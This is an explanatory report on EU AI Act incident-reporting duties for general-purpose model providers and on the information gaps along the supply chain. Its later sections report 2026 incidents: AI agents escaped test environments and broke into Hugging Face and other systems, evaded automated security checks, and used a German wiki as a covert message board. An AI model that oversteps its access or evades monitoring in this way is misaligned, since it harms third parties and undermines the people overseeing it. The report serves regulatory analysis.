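# How providers of general-purpose AI models learn of serious incidents in other companies' products under EU law

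## The chain from model to user, and what a serious incident is

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind today's chatbots, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is the model provider. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have the heaviest duties because faults in these models, or misuse of them, could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

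One of these duties is to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers. Reporting is fairly simple when the harm involves the provider's own chatbot. But people often use a model through a product that another company has built and sells under another name. When such a product causes harm, the model provider may hear of it late or never. This report examines how information about these incidents can reach the provider, and where it gets lost.

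### Who stands between the model and the user

A model can reach users by three routes. In the simplest, the provider builds the model into its own product, such as a chatbot or coding tool, and offers it directly to the public.

Customers can also pay for access to a model that stays on a server. Their software sends the model text and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). The server may belong to the provider or to a cloud platform, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that sells access to other companies' models from its own servers.

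The remaining route is to publish the model's parameters, or weights, for download. Anyone can then run this open-weight model on their own machines without the provider's involvement, or train it further to produce a derivative. An open licence does not free the provider of a systemic-risk model from its duties (Arab48's report on the start of enforcement, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

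At least two other organisations usually stand between a model's provider and the person the model affects. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) defines a downstream provider as a company that builds an AI system on top of someone else's model. The company offers that system under its own name. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* defines a deployer as a business that uses an AI system in a professional capacity. Banks, schools and hospitals can all be deployers. The affected person comes last in the chain and may not know that AI was involved.

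The term "provider" can mislead because the Act uses it for providers of models and providers of AI systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes providers of AI systems as organisations that develop AI systems, have others develop them, or substantially modify them. Downstream providers belong to this group. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model is both kinds of provider.

In an invented example, a hospital uses an assistant to draft letters telling patients what medication to take and how much. The software firm that makes the assistant has no model of its own and buys access to a systemic-risk model through a cloud platform. One letter gives a wrong dose, and the patient follows it and dies. The hospital is the deployer, the software firm is the downstream provider, and the patient is the affected person. The hospital knows about the death, but the software firm may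 not. The software firm knows which model wrote the letter, and the hospital may not have that information either. The model provider, two companies away from the hospital, does not know that the patient died or that its model wrote the letter.

### A harm done by a system, a duty placed on the maker of a model

Article 3(49) of the Act contains the definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

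- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Any one of the four is enough. The harm may follow indirectly, so the hospital death counts even though the patient, and perhaps a nurse, acted on the letter before the death. But the definition covers only harm that has happened. If a pharmacist had spotted the wrong dose in time, the case would have been a near miss and would not have counted.

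Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days.

The definition of a serious incident concerns malfunctions of AI systems, but the duty in Article 55(1)(c) falls on the provider of a model. A model is a set of parameters that turns an input into an output. An AI system is what somebody builds around it, such as the instructions, the connection to patient records, the screen and the checks before a letter goes out. In the hospital case, the model provider built only the model. Article 55(1)(c) does not specify whose systems the model provider has to keep track of.

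The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents concerns Article 73, a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, the class that the Act regulates most closely. The Commission expressly left the model providers' duty out of the draft, as the law firm Freshfields also pointed out to its clients.

Article 55(1)(c) can be read widely or narrowly. The wide reading requires a model provider to report a serious incident in any system that runs on its model, whoever built the system. This reading seems the better one, because Article 3(49) counts the death of a single person as a serious incident and Article 55(1)(c) uses the same term without narrowing it. A provider could argue for the narrow reading on the ground that Article 55 is about systemic risk, which recital 110 of the Act illustrates with major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, and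 that one wrong dose in one hospital is neither. The wide reading is also much more demanding, since the provider has to learn of harm in products it has never seen.

The misfit also causes trouble at the start of the chain, before any product exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

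### What applies in December 2026

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains this grace period as time for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Under Article 111(3) of the Act, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Whether a provider is already in breach therefore depends partly on when it released the model.

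Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment of the Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

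The AI Office used its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies, including Chinese firms, received such requests, and one of the questions was how they monitor a model once it is on the market. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told reporters in November that all of them had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

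### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 is short, so most of the detail on reporting comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, which independent experts wrote at the Commission's invitation. The Code is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed it as an adequate way for model providers to show that they comply with the Act. Of its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, only the last concerns systemic-risk models. Commitment 9 of that chapter deals with serious incidents. The Commission later added a reporting form whose fields follow Commitment 9. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the form to 4 November 2025.

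The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It separately names xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and gives no other breakdown by chapter. The 21 signatories may not all have systemic-risk models, since a company without one may still sign the chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The chapter is meant for providers with systemic-risk duties. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that there would be only about 5 to 15 of these, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

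Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all signatories, and each also runs a cloud platform. The chapter covers them as makers of models, but it contains no commitments for a company as a seller of another company's model, which is the platform's role in the hospital example.

Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the Code, and according to TechInformed, the first list of signatories contained no Chinese company. Article 55 still binds companies that have not signed if their models meet the test for systemic risk. They have to show compliance by other means, such as an analysis of the gaps between their own measures and the Code's, and can expect more requests for information than signatories receive. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The Code's deadlines do not strictly bind Meta, but a regulator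 deciding whether a report came "without undue delay" will probably have them in mind.

### When the deadlines start

Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed number of days that depends on the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report no later than |
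|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The second row has no counterpart in Article 3(49). When the Code uses a term that the Act defines, the Act's definition prevails, so it is debatable whether a breach that causes none of the Act's four harms is a serious incident.

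The Code's wording otherwise resolves part of the mismatch between system and model, at least for signatories. An incident counts if the involvement of a signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, so a death that occurs in another company's product can count. It is enough to suspect this link "with reasonable likelihood". The first report may have gaps, but the signatory must mark them. The signatory must then provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

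Each of these periods starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". No deadline therefore applies until a provider knows both that someone was seriously harmed and that its model played a part.

Providers still cannot safely rely on ignorance, because Article 55(1)(c) separately requires them to keep track of incidents. Signatories also undertake to look for incidents and make it easy for others to report them. A provider that deliberately avoided learning about incidents would break those commitments even if no reporting period ever began. The harder case is a provider that makes a reasonable effort and still hears nothing, because it has probably broken no rule but the AI Office has no report.

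Events in 2026 suggest that this is a real possibility. OpenAI has said it learned of its own models' intrusion only after Hugging Face had made it public, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. A spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Risto Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Virkkunen explained why three days later in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said companies had been filing reports, but the Commission lacked an overall view because the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

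Her remarks were an official's impression, given without figures. The cases she described were escapes from test environments, where conditions are very different from those in a hospital ward. But even though the developer runs the model, the environment and the logs in a test, OpenAI says it needed an outsider to tell it what had happened. In the hospital example, the software firm or the platform may hold the logs that could link the letter to the model. Recital 10 of the Code warns that the relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident.

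The hospital might take two months to connect the death with the letter, and the software firm might need another month to establish that the dose came from the model and not from a faulty patient record. If the firm then writes to the model provider, the provider has ten days from that notice to report, so a report made about three months after the death can still be on time. If the firm corrects its product and writes to nobody, the ten days may never start.

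## Which reports the AI Act requires between companies

No article of the AI Act requires the software firm in the hospital example to notify the model provider. The Act does require model providers to give their customers technical documentation. It also requires deployers to report harm to the company that made the system, and that company to report it to a national authority. Some of these duties have deadlines counted in days.

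Most of the duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain systems in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The maker of a high-risk system that runs on another company's model is a downstream provider. The market surveillance authority in the table is the national body that supervises most AI systems in a member state.

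| Sender | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (Article 53(1)(b)) | Downstream provider | Downstream provider intends to build the model into a system | None in the Act; 14 days for further requests under the Code | 2 August 2025 |
| Supplier of a component, including a model (Article 25(4)) | Maker of a high-risk system | Supply of the component | Set by written agreement | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
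| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26(5)) | Maker of the system, then importer or distributor and market surveillance authority | Serious incident | "Immediately"; 24 hours in the Commission's draft guidance | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Maker of a high-risk system (Article 73) | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026, with little effect so far |
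| Maker of any AI system (Regulation 2019/1020) | Market surveillance authority | Reason to believe that the system presents a risk | No number of days | 2 August 2026 |

### Documentation from the model provider

Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum content: the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and information about the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

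The Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice adds a deadline. Its signatories, which do not include xAI, promise to answer a downstream provider's request for further necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

Annex XII does not mention incidents, but an incident could still affect the documentation. If a provider learned that its model often confused milligrams with micrograms, it would have trouble calling a description of the model's limits up to date if it left this out. The model provider may also guess that something has gone wrong if the software firm asks how the model handles dosage units, but the firm does not have to explain why it is asking.

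For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the maker of the system and any supplier of tools, services or components, including models. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give so that the maker can comply with the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Suppliers of free and open-source components need no agreement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

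Article 25 also covers companies that turn an existing system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The adapting company becomes the provider of the high-risk system, and the original provider must cooperate closely with it and give it the necessary information. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

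Even this downward flow of information may work poorly. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with software and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a list of questions for a recruitment tool built on another company's model. They concluded that the maker of such a tool struggles to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, both before and after the tool goes on the market. They based this on a legal analysis and one simplified example, without empirical testing. The maker of a high-risk system still has a legal claim to this information, whereas the model provider has no such claim to be told of incidents.

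### Incident reports from the deployer

Suppose an employer uses a CV-ranking tool that a software firm built on a systemic-risk model and first sold in January 2028, when the rules for high-risk recruitment systems will apply. After some months, the employer's staff notice that the tool has been rejecting well-qualified women. The European Commission's draft guidance lists excluding candidates by gender or ethnicity among its examples of a reportable breach of fundamental rights, but it would count only breaches that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale.

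Under Article 26(5), the employer must immediately inform the software firm, as the system's provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. In the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the employer cannot reach the firm, the employer takes on the firm's reporting duties. Under the draft, a firm counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours.

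Deployers must also monitor how a high-risk system performs and, "where relevant", inform its provider. The provider needs this information for the monitoring system that Article 72 requires it to run while the product is in use. The Act does not define when information is relevant or how much of it the deployer must share. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, infer from the Act's rules on automatic logs that deployers must share these logs, and suggest that the provider could set out the details in its instructions for use.

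The software firm must then report to the authority under Article 73 as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states). If the facts are incomplete, the firm may send a partial report first. In Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's copy of these provisions, the days run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. In the draft guidance they run from when the provider becomes aware, which makes sense if the reference to the deployer covers only deployers that have to report in the provider's place.

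The firm must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. If it finds that the model was scoring women's CVs lower, it could rewrite its instructions to the model, add a check on the results or switch to a competitor's model. Any of these could be an adequate correction, and the firm could make it without contacting the model provider, even if the same model is ranking CVs in other firms' tools.

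### Could another clause oblige the firm to tell the model provider?

Article 26(5) probably does not require the employer to inform the model provider. Article 26 is about deployers of high-risk AI systems, and paragraph 5 names "the provider" alongside the importer and the distributor, who handle the system. The deployer's information also feeds into monitoring under Article 72, which is the system provider's task. A literal reading could still include the model provider, because Article 3(3) defines "provider" to include companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Even on that reading, the duty would fall on the employer, which may not know whose model the tool uses.

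The model provider is a party to the written agreement under Article 25(4), but the article lists only what the provider, as supplier, must give the maker of the system. The two companies may add a clause under which the maker reports incidents to the model provider, but the Act does not require one.

After an incident, Article 73(6) requires the provider of the system to cooperate with the authorities and, where relevant, with the notified body, the independent organisation that checks certain products before sale. Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify a duty for the companies in the chain to cooperate with one another in the investigation.

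Of the Act's provisions, Article 20 comes closest to requiring a recall notice. A maker that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, the importers and its authorised representative. The article does not list suppliers, including the company whose model may have caused the problem. Because it names each recipient, a court would have little reason to add another.

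The Act's rules on models do not require other companies to report incidents to model providers either. Recital 114 suggests that providers of systemic-risk models could cooperate with relevant actors along the value chain, but those actors have no matching duty to respond. Article 89(2) lets downstream providers complain if they think a model provider has broken the Act, but they do not have to, and the complaint would go to the AI Office rather than to the model provider.

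Meyers and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators, universities and companies. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. The executive summary describes the gap only for models without systemic risk, where model providers, downstream providers and deployers need not share information about serious incidents with one another. The body of the paper adds that deployers and system providers are also "not obliged to share information about serious incidents" with providers of systemic-risk models.

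The paper suggests that lawmakers left out reporting duties for smaller models to avoid making their providers monitor customers' systems. That explanation does not work for systemic-risk models, whose providers must track and report incidents. The paper also points out that if one customer tells a model provider about an incident, the Act does not specifically require the provider to warn its other customers, whose products may have the same weakness.

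Meyers and colleagues propose requiring every company in the chain to share the information others need to meet their obligations and resolve incidents. They suggest that lawmakers set general principles and the AI Office publish guidance on what to share, because a fixed list of roles soon goes out of date. They give cloud platforms as an example. The one in the hospital case could be important for spotting problems, but the Act barely covers such intermediaries, and none of the duties in the table mentions them.

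The paper appeared in November 2025, before *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment's recitals, which explain its purpose and main changes, mention no new duty to report incidents to a model provider.

### How few systems the reporting duties cover

The reporting chain from deployer to authority would probably not cover the hospital's letter assistant. Annex III does not list drafting letters to patients. If the assistant only puts a doctor's notes into plain language, it is probably not a medical device either, so the hospital would not have to report the death under Article 26(5).

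If the assistant calculates doses, it may well be a medical device and, depending on its class, a high-risk system. If it is high-risk, the hospital would have to inform the software firm of the death. But for medical devices, Article 73(10) limits the firm's report under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental-rights law, so the firm would report the death under the separate rules for medical devices.

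AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, raise a similar problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because that classification depends mainly on intended use. An agent sold for general office work can do serious damage without triggering the reporting duties in Articles 26 or 73. The paper also argues that agents worsen the existing information imbalance between model providers, system providers and deployers.

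For systems that are not high-risk, Meyers and colleagues point to Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general rules on product supervision, which the Act extends to all AI systems. On their reading, a system's provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This could apply to the software firm today, but its report would go to the authority, as reports under Article 73 do.

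The 2026 amendment narrowed the chain further by moving machinery into the group of products, such as cars and aircraft, to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must add equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 to the machinery rules by August 2028. For high-risk systems in other regulated products, the Commission may also limit parts of Articles 17 to 25 where product law already protects people equally well, which could affect the written agreements with suppliers.

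### What the postponement changed

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 25 and 26, officially because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until these rules apply, Article 26(5) does not require deployers to tell anyone about a serious incident.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113, which lists the exceptions to this general starting date. The exceptions do not include Chapter IX, which contains Article 73. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the same date.

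Article 73 formally applies already, but it probably binds almost nobody. It addresses providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market before Chapter III's date of application, the Act applies to the companies that make and use it only if its design changes significantly from that date. All systems on sale today fall into this group. A national authority could object that lawmakers left Article 73 out of the postponement and that Annex III is clear enough to identify the systems concerned, but Article 111(2) makes this argument hard to sustain.

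Article 111(2) will keep some systems outside the reporting chain well beyond 2027. Under recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, if one unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Articles 26 and 73 for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the AI model inside a tool may well be a significant design change, but Article 111(2) does not address that case.

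The Commission's guidance on Article 73 also seems unfinished. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until September, and consulted on it until 7 November. Latham & Watkins (2025), a law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The draft was still on the Commission's website in May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. Several lists in the draft stop partway through, including the one that explains when a deployer may treat a provider as unreachable. The 24-hour limits are therefore only the Commission's provisional view.

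Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans under Article 72. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

A company that modifies a model can become a model provider itself, which affects who must report an incident to the AI Office and what the original provider is likely to hear about it.

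The Act does not define how much a company must modify a model to become the provider of the modified version. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company does not know how much that was, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for systemic-risk models, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

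Few companies will reach these numbers. If training a model took 6 × 10^25 operations, a modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 to meet the criterion, which is twice the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own documents, uses a tiny fraction of this. The Commission described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking" and left room to change it. The AI Office addressed modified models again in a 2026 Q&A, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026). The recitals of the 2026 amendment do not discuss the subject.

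Below the threshold, the original company remains the model provider. If the software firm had fine-tuned the model on old hospital letters, the original company could still have to report the death, since its model was involved. But the wrong dose might have come from the firm's training data, which the original company may never have seen. The Act does not oblige the firm to tell the original company what it changed.

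A company that modifies a model beyond the threshold takes on a provider's duties for its own version. If that version has systemic risk, the company must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. It does not have to inform the original provider, even if the fault comes from the original training and is present in every other product built on that model.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose deciding whether a company that modifies a model becomes a provider by combining a computing-power threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. A company could then become a provider by making a model dangerous, even if the modification used little computing power, and modifiers would have to report more incidents. Hacker and Holweg also propose that the original provider and the modifier test their models jointly, and that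 the EU create a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. The database could show the original provider which companies had modified its model, but the provider would still need another source to learn that one of the resulting products had harmed somebody.

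## The view that model providers should find incidents themselves

Since no other company has to tell the model provider about an incident, the Code of Practice requires the provider to look for incidents itself. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter commit to doing this throughout a model's life and to putting enough staff and money into the work.

Commission officials have argued along the same lines. On 31 July 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, one official told reporters that the incidents showed "the importance of really putting in place the necessary monitoring activities by the developers" (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order"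 (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Neither official claimed that only providers should be looking for incidents, and that is not the Code's position either.

### Why a few companies should do the searching

The chairs who led the chapter's drafting used their estimate of 5 to 15 providers to argue for limiting the duties to the most advanced models, but the estimate also supports the case for provider monitoring. An authority can read the incident procedures of 15 companies, interview the staff who run them and compare the results, but it could not do the same for every hospital, bank and software firm that uses a model. The AI Office is small for the job it already has. The EU added 38 people to it just before enforcement began, according to Financial Express, whereas the chairs had called for 100 in its AI safety unit alone.

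The provider also knows the model best. A signatory's final report to the AI Office must contain a root cause analysis covering the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. In the hospital example, the software firm could show which letter contained the wrong dose. The model provider could test whether the model tends to make that mistake, and retrain it if so. If ten software firms each came across one strange dose, each might dismiss it as a fluke, but a provider that heard from all ten would see a pattern. The Code also requires signatories to record any data on near misses that they can reasonably connect to a serious incident, so a dose that a pharmacist caught in time could appear in a report on a later death.

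A provider can also correct the fault for every customer at once, while a software firm can only correct its own product. Under the Code, signatories consider incidents in their continuing risk assessment. After a serious incident or near miss, they may also have to update their Model Report, where they explain to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable.

### Looking beyond the provider's own service

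Measure 3.5 of the Code, on monitoring after a model's release, requires signatories to monitor the model in any of their own products built on it. It has no equivalent requirement for other companies' products. Instead, it lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account but do not have to adopt individually.

Several of these methods could detect incidents in other companies' products. They include collecting feedback from end users, offering anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, talking regularly to affected groups, and watching public forums, social media and software repositories. Another is to gather information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and any resulting incidents. The hospital death would be one such incident if the provider's terms prohibited dosage advice without a clinician's check and the software firm had ignored this.

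Measure 9.1 is firmer, requiring signatories to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell companies that modify the model, downstream providers, users and other third parties about direct channels for reporting incidents.

Signatories have to inform people of reporting channels "if available", and the reports may go to the signatory or to the AI Office. Read literally, the measure would allow a signatory to direct its customers to the AI Office and receive no reports itself. Help Net Security describes the channels that the AI Office opened in August as a complaints tool that excludes breaches of model providers' duties, a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, and a channel for downstream providers that suspect a model provider of breaking the Act. None of these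 suits a software firm that only wants to report a wrong dose.

If a local newspaper reports the hospital death, the article will name the hospital and perhaps the software firm, but probably not the model. The model provider can then connect the death to its model only if it knows which products run on it. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information", and does not oblige them to find out. When the software firm buys access through a cloud platform, the model provider may not even know that the firm is a customer, and usage data may not help.

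The monitoring is also meant for systemic risks. Under the chapter's recitals, signatories are to interpret every commitment in light of systemic risk, and Measure 3.5 concerns whether such risks remain acceptable. The Code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A team set up to watch for these would be looking for people who plan attacks. It could easily miss a fatal confusion between milligrams and micrograms, even though the Code sets a ten-day deadline for reporting a single death.

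### What the incidents of 2026 show

Three sets of incidents that reached the Commission in 2026 tested provider monitoring. All involved the providers' own agents, and none took place in a customer's product.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack first and disclosed on 16 July that AI agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. A day later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that it was looking at the same incident, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have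 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received a notification (Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Commission officials have said the notification came before the public statement. If so, OpenAI notified the Commission within about a day of making the connection, while the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

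Yet OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. An internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has accepted, with hindsight, that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). The Code's deadline for reporting the breach could not have started in June, because the agents did not break into Hugging Face until July. Better monitoring tools might not have helped much, since the existing tool did raise an alert and people misjudged it.

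Anthropic found its own cases, but apparently only because of OpenAI's. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, it reviewed more than 140,000 past evaluation runs and identified three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. It published the findings on 30 July. The Commission officials said that Anthropic, too, had informed them before going public, but gave no date. Anthropic's review is the best evidence for the view that providers should do the searching, because it had the records and found the incidents once it knew what to look for. Providers could not do the same kind of review for customers whose data they do not keep.

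In the third case, it is not clear when or how OpenAI first learned of the incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. Four security researchers reconstructed the episode and counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents (Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*). Outside researchers discovered it, and existing monitoring had missed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the same article cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September.

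On 7 September Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived (CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent the report "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's confirmation seems the better evidence, because several news organisations quoted it, including The Brussels Times in *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

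Euractiv's main story was about another case, which OpenAI had not formally reported. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

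OpenAI may have been entitled to do so. The Next Web points out that the agents on the wiki stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so no reporting deadline clearly applied. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers tests, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, and Bastians and Herbosch also consider the Hugging Face incident reportable. This dispute would not arise in the hospital example, where the model is already on sale.

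These cases cannot show how often providers miss incidents in customers' products. They give some reason for pessimism, since OpenAI had its own alerts and still needed the victim's help, and the model provider in the hospital example has neither alerts nor a victim's help.

The comparison is imperfect, though. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that OpenAI's agents had evaded automated security checks, which a tool for drafting letters would have no reason to do. An incorrect letter is also a written record, and it gives the family good reason to complain. But they would complain to the hospital, whereas Hugging Face announced its breach publicly.

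### Why look, if knowing starts the clock?

The Code's deadlines start only when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a provider that looks less will have fewer deadlines to meet. Reports can lead to questions from EU regulators, bad press and possibly fines. A provider that searches carefully for incidents in its customers' products may therefore look more dangerous than a competitor that does not. The Next Web also points out that even a provider acting in good faith cannot report incidents it has missed.

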